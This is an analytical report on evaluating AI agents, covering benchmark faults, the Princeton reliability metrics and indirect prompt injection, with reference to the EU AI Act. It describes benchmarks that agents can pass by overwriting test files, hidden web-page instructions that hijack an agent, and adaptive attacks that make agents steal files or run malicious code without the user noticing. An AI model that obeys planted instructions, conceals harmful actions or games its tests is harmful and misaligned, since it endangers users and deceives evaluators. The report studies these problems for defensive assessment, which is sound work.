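Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults kept scores below about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. The faults also distorted the ranking. On the original airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, the Chinese model Qwen3 49% and GPT-5 45%. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 scored 79%, Claude Sonnet 4 72% and Qwen3 59%. A company that chose among these models by the original scores would have rejected GPT-5, which did best once the tasks were corrected.

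Some corrections are open to dispute too. In one task, the customer says that somebody at the airline has already approved her cancellation by phone. The original key did not include a cancellation, but in the corrected key the agent checks the reservation and cancels it. An airline worried about fraud might prefer the original answer, so the choice depends on company policy, which an outside auditor cannot settle.

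A separate audit by Kirgis and colleagues found problems in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Without those tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only about 1.6% on the removed tasks. The auditors looked for faults partly by searching for tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing hard tasks will raise any score. But they also checked each task by hand, and they learned of the Amazon team's similar result only afterwards. Princeton's leaderboard now has a reduced version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, with 26 tasks, on which 13 agents score between 32% and 83%.

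Other benchmarks have these problems too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) develops a checklist and applies it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Its first requirement, task validity, is that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Its second, outcome validity, is that the grade should be positive if and only if the agent has solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks failed on task validity, seven failed on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

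| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Some tasks require the agent to change nothing. | An agent that does nothing scores 38%. |
| SWE-Lancer, programming | The agent can overwrite the test files. | An agent can score 100% without solving a task. |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout. | Scores are about 31 percentage points too high. |
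| WebArena, website tasks | The software ignores irrelevant extra text in answers, and a language model used as a grader accepts empty ones. | Scores are 1.4 to 5.2 points too high. |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites changed after the benchmark's release. | One agent's score is 28 points too low. |

An agent that does nothing can score well on τ-bench, much like the program that marks every police report as genuine. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the agent should refuse. An agent that returns an empty reply passes these tasks because it leaves the database correct. It scores 38%, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. The problem persists in a later version, τ²-bench, where *Veritas* (2026) counts 24 airline tasks whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged. Reports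 of a success rate should therefore include the score of an agent that does nothing.

For tests that compare end states, Zhu and colleagues recommend that the answer key include every acceptable end state, that the comparison cover records the agent should have left alone, and that the required end state be too complex to reach by accident. The first is the hardest to follow because someone has to think of every acceptable end state in advance. This is manageable for a refund with a fixed policy but much harder for a task such as planning a trip.

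### The newest scores

Sierra has added many of the community's corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, which came with τ²-bench, the customer also has tools, and the agent has to guide her through repairing a mobile phone connection. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (*J-tau*, October 2026) translated the benchmark into Japanese and found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid.

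Yano and colleagues also found a fault in how the software calculates scores. If a model returns an empty reply or a badly formed tool call, the software treats this as a technical problem, retries up to three times, and leaves the run out of the average if the problem continues. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its airline runs with empty replies and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures, it scored 28.7%. The table shows results for five models on the English tasks, averaged over three runs per task.

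| Success rate (%) | Airline, original scoring | Airline, corrected scoring | Retail, corrected scoring | Telecom, corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 98.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.0 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3 | 28.7 | 50.9 | 52.0 |

With corrected scoring, the airline tasks still separate small models from large ones, but the three large models are less than one point apart, and a single task is worth two points. The telecom tasks separate them better, though the top scores leave little room for improvement. On the Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.4% on telecom, 90.7% on airline and 84.5% on retail.

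The best models' remaining failures on the English airline tasks may be due more to faults in the tasks than to the models. Yano and colleagues repaired six of the 47 airline tasks they compared. Before the repair, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27.8% of its runs on those six tasks and 95.1% of its runs on the other 41. The six faulty tasks therefore accounted for about two-thirds of its failures.

Newer tasks are harder. τ³-Bench adds a simulated bank, where the agent must find the relevant rules in 698 internal documents before it acts. At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of these tasks. It completed only 40% when given the right documents, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) has a coding agent build the customer-service agent from a company's records and a client's requirements. The best system, Claude Opus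 5 with the programming tool Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents built by experts.

The harder tasks can separate strong models again, but a provider under Article 15 has to show how well its own agent performs for its intended purpose, with its own tools and company policy. A rank on simulated airline tasks doesn't measure that. The provider can use the same method with tasks it writes itself, but the answer key then has to be more accurate than the agent. If the provider wants to declare a 95% success rate and the answer key is wrong on one task in ten, most of the failures it counts could be errors in the key.

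## The Princeton reliability study of fifteen models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure how an agent copes when a tool fails, whether it notices its own failures, and how much harm they do. A success rate does not show these things, even with pass^k beside it. The researchers tested 14 models for the first version, published in February 2026, and 15 for the final one. Their main finding is that agents became much more accurate in two years but only slightly more reliable. That finding depends on the definition of reliability, and the researchers changed one of their formulas between the two versions.

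Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. The researchers did not use this definition because nobody has settled what counts as a failure for an agent, which requests it will receive or what conditions it will work in. These reasons apply less to a high-risk system under the AI Act, because its provider must specify an intended purpose and the conditions of use.

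The researchers looked instead at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes, and found four properties that matter in all these fields. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way each time. Robustness is how well it performs when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can detect when it is likely to fail. Safety, which they define narrowly, is how often it breaks rules and how severe the consequences are.

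### How the tests worked

The researchers used two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. Software checks the short final answer. The other set is the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench in which Cuadron and colleagues had found no errors. The oldest of the fifteen models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, date from spring 2024, and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, dates from May 2026.

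Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature to zero, so that the model always chose the most likely next word. The runs still differed because of details such as rounding and server load. The researchers acknowledge that agents may be less consistent at the higher temperatures that some tasks need.

They then made conditions harder in three ways. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each request in five ways to imitate hurried users ("population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"). A fault injection test made each tool call fail with a probability of 0.2. In a third test, the tools returned the same data in a different format, so a departure at "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

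After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. GPT-4o served as a model judge, a language model that grades another system's work. It checked the trajectories for rule violations, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

The final version also fixed leaks of the answers to GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the correct answers were in a file that the agents could open, and agents often went straight to websites that had copies of the answers.

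### The twelve metrics

The table lists the metrics and the range of scores across the 15 agents on the dashboard. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Trajectory, mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often | 0.77–0.90 |
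| Consistency | Trajectory, order | Whether the actions come in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether runs cost the same in money, time and calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Performance when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Performance when data formats and tool interfaces change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Performance when users reword requests | 0.76–0.96 |
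| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Both of these together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

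If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². With five runs per task, the score is 1 if all succeed or all fail, and 0.36 if four succeed. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

The two trajectory metrics can give different results. Suppose an agent looks up an order, checks the stock, charges the card and sends an email. In the next run it charges the card before checking the stock. Both runs use each tool the same number of times, so the agent scores 1 for the mix of actions, but it scores 0.5 for their order because two of the four positions differ.

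Robustness is a ratio with an upper limit of 1:

robustness = min(accuracy under disturbance / normal accuracy, 1)

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.90.

For predictability, suppose an agent states 90% confidence on each of five tasks and completes four. Its confidence is ten points above its 80% success rate, so its calibration score is 0.90. But its confidence is the same on every task, so it doesn't help identify the one that failed. The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This agent's Brier score is 1 − (4 × 0.1² + 0.9²)/5, or 0.83. If it had stated 20% confidence on the task it failed, its Brier score would have been 0.98.

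The safety score is 1 minus the risk, where risk is the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity of those violations. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in four tasks out of 100 has a risk of 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.01, the same as an agent that commits one violation of the worst kind in 100 tasks.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The researchers left safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. They argue that an agent which causes catastrophic harm in 1% of cases should not get a high safety score, and they would treat safety as a requirement. But that agent would still score 0.99 on their own safety metric, so an assessor would need to see the severe violations listed individually.

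The judge scores the severity of each error from 0 to 10 and labels scores of 6 to 8 "high", a band that includes exposing personal data. However, the study counts these errors as medium and gives them a weight of 0.5.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. According to Princeton University, the 2026 models are noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that it is easier to behave consistently with τ-bench's fixed set of airline tools than on the open web.

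Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The researchers think this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

Most agents handled failing tools well, with 12 of the 15 scoring at least 0.95 on that test. Only two scored that high when users reworded their requests. The four most accurate agents scored between 0.84 and 0.90 on this test, so they succeeded on 10–16% fewer tasks when the wording changed. The drop was larger on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search. These results are relevant to Article 15(4), which covers errors and inconsistencies that arise from interaction with people. Unusual wording is an obvious cause of such errors.

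Newer models are better calibrated. Their ability to tell success from failure has generally improved on τ-bench but mostly stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Despite the improvement on τ-bench, most models' confidence on the airline tasks was no better than chance at identifying failures. The most accurate agent on the dashboard has a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but an airline cannot use that figure to decide which cases its staff should check.

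The newest models also broke fewer rules. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

### One name, two formulas

The February version calculated outcome consistency differently. It divided the variance of the results, s², by p(1 − p) and subtracted the ratio from 1:

outcome consistency = 1 − s² / (p(1 − p))

The researchers used the sample variance, which divides by the number of runs minus one. With five runs, this makes s² exactly 1.25 times p(1 − p) whenever the results are mixed, and the formula gives −0.25. Scores could not go below zero, as Princeton University's *Methodology* page explained at the time, so every task with mixed results scored zero. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it.

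| Successes in five runs | February 2026 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The old metric was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, which is reasonable to measure but wasn't what the researchers intended. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The range is now 55% to 87%, although some of the models and the GAIA setup have also changed.

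If an agent had an 80% chance of success in every run of every task, it would score about 0.33 on average with the old formula and 0.49 with the new one, given five runs per task. The new score also depends on the number of runs, because a few runs can agree by luck. With 20 runs per task, the same agent would average 0.39.

Article 15 requires providers to declare their accuracy metrics, and a name such as "outcome consistency" is not enough. A buyer who sees 0.49 for one agent and 0.39 for another could be looking at identical agents whose scores were calculated differently. The provider should state the formula, the number of runs per task and the version of the software that calculated the score.

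The paper and the *Methodology* page differ on how to calculate two metrics. If an agent states 90% confidence on every task, its discrimination score is 0 under the paper's formula, which gives no credit for ties, but 0.5 under the *Methodology* page, where Princeton University counted ties as half. The paper's appendix describes resource consistency as a comparison of successful runs only, while the *Methodology* page included failed ones.

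### How hard the fault test was

The high scores for fault robustness are less impressive than they look because the test software retries a failed call up to three times before it reports an error, according to the code in the appendix of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so all three fail in 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). With faults in 20% of calls, the agent receives an error on only about 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls has an 81% chance of receiving none.

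The test also leaves out the fault behind the double refund, where the payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. The Princeton software either runs the tool and returns the result, or returns an error without running it, so trying again after an error is always safe.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested that fault and others like it, using recorded model responses and varying only the software that carried them out. In 200 cases where a crash or a repeated request could duplicate an action, simple versions of the software duplicated it 117 times. A version that logged every action, gave it a unique identifier and checked the target system after a crash never duplicated one. Without that check, the software still made no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes it could not determine whether the action had happened. A provider may therefore improve robustness more by changing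 the scaffold than by changing the model.

How testers grade recovery also matters. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents file incident reports in GitLab, a platform for software projects, while tools failed, and checked both the final records and the steps the agents had to take. In 318 of 1,879 runs, the records were correct but the agent had not met all the requirements, usually because it had not read the files it was reporting on. These runs used older models. In later experiments, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Claude completed every case in which recovery was possible. So recent models probably handle simple faults well, though the Princeton test is weak evidence for this.

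The Princeton researchers tested robustness only against natural variation and accidental faults, so a high robustness score is not evidence of the resilience to attack that paragraph 5 of Article 15 requires.

### Good scores for weak agents

An agent can score well on consistency and robustness while failing most of its tasks. The least accurate agent on the dashboard fails five tasks out of six. It still gets a perfect score for fault robustness, and its outcome consistency (0.80) is the fifth highest because it mostly fails the same tasks every time. The robustness ratio measures only the relative drop in accuracy, so an agent that falls from 20% to 18% gets the same 0.90 as one that falls from 80% to 72%. The agent that returns an empty reply to every airline customer would be perfectly consistent and robust, and would never break a rule.

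The study's overall reliability score still depends partly on accuracy, although the researchers wanted to measure the two separately and ask developers to report both. For example, an agent that always states 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, its overall reliability score rises by 0.1, even though it has become no better at recognising its mistakes.

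In an open review on PREreview, a preprint review site, the reviewer recommends the paper but criticises the equal weights. The reviewer points out that harm matters far more than variable costs in financial services, and that related metrics may count the same quality twice. The weights also affect the main finding. Nearly all agents score high on robustness, which narrows the differences between their overall scores. Without robustness, those scores would range from about 0.58 to 0.83 instead of 0.69 to 0.87.

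The small number of tasks also limits the study. On τ-bench, a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points, which is often more than the difference between the best agents. The researchers also used only one scaffold for each benchmark and did not measure how often the model judge was wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues also respond to a more basic objection, that agents will become reliable once they are accurate enough. They accept that an agent that never fails is automatically consistent, but consider current models too far from that point. They estimate that autonomous agents in high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate problem. To show even 99.9% with 95% confidence, a provider would need about 3,000 runs in a row without a failure, whereas the 26 airline tasks with five runs each provide 130.

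They also concede that slower progress is not necessarily slow. If the trend in the first version continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable within three years. They doubt it will, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

### Whether varied routes are a fault

Two of the twelve metrics penalise an agent for reaching the same result in a different way. The researchers defend this with the example of an agent that sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock. If something interrupts the run, the customer may have paid for an item the shop does not have. Varied routes also make an agent harder to audit. But the researchers agree that variety can help an agent get around obstacles, and suggest leaving these metrics out of the score where variety is useful.

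Some evidence suggests that variation is a warning sign of failure. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 different routes in ten runs of the same question, and those with more varied routes failed more often. This does not show that variation causes failure, since a hard question could cause both.

The remedy for variation depends on its cause. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes three causes: randomness in the model or its environment, ambiguous instructions, and changes in the agent's plan. If the instructions are ambiguous, the provider should rewrite the task before attributing the variation to the agent.

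A sensible compromise would be to compare only the steps that change something. It makes little difference whether an agent looks up the customer or the flight first, but the order of a payment and a cancellation can matter a lot.

### Later tests and uses

Several of the same researchers applied four of the metrics to another benchmark, in which agents rerun the code behind scientific papers. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran five agents five more times on 39 tasks. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, which fits the objection that the two go together. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of only 32.1%, whereas on the airline tasks agents were overconfident. A provider therefore can't assume that calibration measured on one kind of work holds for another. None of the five agents could identify its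 own failures better than chance, though this result is uncertain because each agent failed only about 14 times.

The scaffold also made a large difference. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the tasks with one scaffold and 95% with another, so a provider that uses the same model in its own product cannot assume the Princeton scores apply to that product.

Newer models still differ in consistency. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of difficult programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 varied most from run to run on individual tasks, yet its total score was the most stable because these differences cancelled out. A provider therefore cannot show that its agent handles the same request consistently just by repeating a whole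 benchmark and getting the same total each time.

The Princeton researchers want regulators to use such metrics. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends that the US standards agency NIST develop standard test protocols. It also suggests that organisations set minimum scores before deploying an agent and retest it regularly, because a model update can change its reliability.

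*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the metrics but rejects a combined score. It recommends a minimum score on each metric, set before testing. An agent with a perfect score for handling faults could still fail because it cannot recognise its own mistakes.

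## Agents attacked through the content they read

An office worker asks an agent to summarise a web page about garden sheds. The page's author has used white text on a white background to hide a request for any AI agent to put a pineapple on the reader's shopping list. The agent writes a good summary and also adds the pineapple. This is a harmless prompt injection. If the agent could send emails or make payments, the same method could cost the worker money.

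The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, calls this kind of attack agent hijacking. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the attack is possible because agents generally combine the developer's instructions and outside data in a single input. The model cannot reliably tell commands from material it is only meant to read.

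Classifiers have no close counterpart to this kind of attack. Someone could word a false police report so that AESIA's example system marks it as genuine, but that would produce one wrong label on the attacker's own text. An agent misled by what it reads can take an action that harms someone who has never dealt with the attacker.

### Why the tests for image classifiers do not carry over

Researchers have studied attacks on image classifiers for more than a decade. The usual test allows the attacker to change every pixel slightly, up to a fixed limit ε:

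max |xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is the original brightness of a pixel and xᵢ′ is its brightness after the attack. If ε is small enough, a person sees the same picture, so the correct label stays the same. The formula defines exactly which images the attacker may use. A tester can search that set for the worst case, and for some networks can prove that no image in it changes the network's label.

An email from a stranger can contain any text of any length, and there is often no clean original to compare it with. The correct behaviour is also hard to define. The agent should use the information in the email but ignore the attacker's instructions, and sometimes it should follow a third party's instructions, for example when the user asks it to do what a landlord's letter requires. AgentDyn, a benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes such helpful instructions, so an agent that ignores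 every instruction in the content it reads will fail some tasks.

Automated attacks also work less well on language models than on image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that simple algorithms needing little compute break image classifiers' defences more reliably than any person can. For language models, automated attacks are slow and need a lot of compute, and skilled people routinely do better. A tester can therefore learn a lot by running a standard attack program against an image classifier, but such a program's failure against an agent is weaker evidence of robustness.

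### What testers measure

*AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark from ETH Zurich, established the usual set-up. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. Each security case combines a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. The attacker's instructions appear where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email. Software then checks whether the agent sent an email or moved money, as τ-bench checks the airline's database. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

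Testers can take four measurements from such a set-up:

- the task success rate without any attack
- the task success rate while under attack
- the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted
- the attack success rate over repeated attempts, which counts an attack as successful if at least one of k attempts works

The attack success rate is misleading without the other figures. An agent that does nothing has a rate of 0%. An agent that stops work at every suspicious sentence might have a rate of 1%, but anyone could stop it with a single email. A weak agent can also look secure because it cannot carry out the attacker's task. AgentDojo checks for this by giving the agent the attacker's task as if it came from the user.

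### Attacks made for one model

CAISI tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks, and tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so the attackers did not need to know the details of each setting.

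Like the provider in AESIA's example, CAISI kept its test cases separate. This let it rule out that its attacks worked only on the tasks it had used to write them.

CAISI also argues against relying on a single average. Across five attack goals, the average success rate was 57%, but the goals ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious program was very damaging and often succeeded. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often, but a provider could not ignore it because even one success would be serious.

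### Defences against an attacker who knows about them

Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in twelve published defences, which suggests that the increase from 11% to 81% was not peculiar to one model. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against users who try to obtain harmful content. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they achieved more than 90% against most of them. The table shows three that they tested on AgentDojo.

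| Defence | How it works | AgentDojo's fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers set trusted text apart. | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The software repeats the user's request after the outside text. | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Developers train the model on examples of attacks. | 2% | 96% |

Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. Attackers who did not know about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases, and those who knew exactly how it worked succeeded in 95%. On a selection of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in an online competition, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

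These rates do not predict what an ordinary fraudster would achieve. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in some tests the attacker could see how suspicious the defence rated each attempt. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They still consider filters worth having for stopping unsophisticated attacks. They write that a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A provider that tests its agent only against a published list of attacks learns little about how it would withstand new ones.

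### A competition with 272,000 attempts

A competition can bring in many inventive attackers at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. This condition is realistic because most users read only the final message. Most users would therefore not notice such an attack, so a provider cannot estimate its attack success rate from customer complaints.

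Every model failed some of the time, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not clearly safer. The co-authors include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were in the test, but the participants did not know which model they were attacking.

Attacks that beat the strongest models usually worked on other models too. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time against the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI, which helped to analyse the data, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the widely transferable attacks may exploit weaknesses that many models share. If so, using a second model to check the first is less effective against attacks too.

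The success rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt, because participants could test an attack and see the agent's response before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Dziemian and colleagues report rates as a share of all attempts. They describe these rates as an upper bound because participants could see the conversation and knew which tool call they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But the average also includes beginners' failed experiments, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the rate for a skilled attacker could be much higher.

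### From 1% to 63%

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once. This is the logic of pass@k, the metric for programmers who can discard their bad attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% success rate, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing. To keep the attacker's chance over 100 attempts below 1%, the provider would need to reduce the success rate to about 0.01% per attempt.

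Repeating an attack raises its chance of success by less than it would if the attempts were independent. In a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. CAISI saw a similar effect when it repeated each of its five attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, although independent attempts at 57% would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

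A likely reason is that attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed easily in others. Suppose half of an agent's scenarios are immune and each attempt on the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each scenario the attacker has succeeded in 43% of them instead of the 63% the formula predicts. The formula therefore overestimates the risk from an attacker who repeats the same attack, and it can underestimate the risk from one who learns from each failure, so the provider has to measure repeated attempts directly.

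Results for Opus 4.5 show how much the circumstances matter.

| Measurement for Claude Opus 4.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Competition, share of all attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Competition attacks that had already beaten at least one model, tried again | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan's strong attack, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan's strong attack, 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Competition, share of scenarios broken at least once in about 12,000 attempts | 35% |
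| Gray Swan's strong attack, 100 attempts | 63% |

A provider could advertise any of these figures as the attack success rate. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider has tested the system. A deployer would learn very little from a percentage without also knowing how many attempts the attackers had, how skilled they were, what they knew about the defences and what harm each success would have caused. Testers of safes have a similar problem, and they rate a safe by how long it withstands someone with particular tools.

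Newer models resist attacks much better. Anthropic published a system card (a test report) with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a general Gray Swan test, attacks against Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also tested its September 2026 model, Mythos 5.1, for prompt injection, and the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes a further improvement.

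Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a good result, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of the ones the agent will face, up to about 2.3% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Attackers also look for the vulnerable scenarios rather than choosing at random. Anthropic obtained its strongest results in its own software, and they may not hold for another company's agent. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

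Some developers do not publish figures that allow a comparison. VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but did not show how attack success rates change over repeated attempts, and Google described Gemini 3's improvements over earlier models without giving absolute rates. A provider that builds an agent on such a model starts with little information about how well the model resists attacks.

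### Whether Article 15 covers prompt injection

Article 15(5) lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue that this list reflects familiar, separate threats and misses those specific to agents. Their main example is prompt injection. A provider could test for all five listed threats without checking how its agent responds to a hostile email.

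The counterargument is that the Act's list of attacks is not exhaustive. The Act requires measures that "include, where appropriate" those against the named attacks, and the paragraph's general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's use is not limited to them. Nannini and colleagues read the Act as a whole in this broader way, as already addressing the risks of agents in principle, although the details need separate work.

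The reply is a convincing reading of the text, since a hidden instruction that makes an agent forward someone's files clearly alters the agent's use. The wording "unauthorised third parties" might be difficult to apply when the attacker is also a legitimate user of the service, such as a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV. The duty should still apply, because the employer invited the applicant to send a CV but not to manipulate the ranking. Gardhouse and Oueslati still have a practical point, because a general duty does not specify which tests a provider should run or when to stop.

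That is the job of the draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have written but not yet published. Its scope statement repeats the Act's list of attacks and does not mention prompt injection, but its definitions cover it. Prompt injection is direct when the attacker personally gives the system instructions, and indirect when the attacker puts them in data that the system later processes, such as a document or web page.

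The distinction between prompt injection and image attacks matters because it affects which of the draft's definitions applies. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a normal one, which does not describe an email written from scratch. Prompt injection does fit the draft's broader definition of model evasion, which covers attacks that alter a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

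According to the table of contents, each of the five attack types in the Act has its own measures for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. Threats to generative AI models, including large language models, share one clause of about a page. The chapter on testing has clauses on what testers should assume the attacker knows, on red-team testing (in which people play the attacker) and on acceptance criteria. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, these are the right subjects. An assessor will mainly want to know whether the acceptance criteria require a particular attack success rate or leave the figure to the provider.

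According to the standard's introduction, if a technique is not reasonably attainable for a certain kind of system, the provider may use another and justify it in the technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC also accepts that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and offers no guarantee against all attacks. A provider could therefore follow the standard and still have an agent that some attackers can hijack.

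### Limits outside the model

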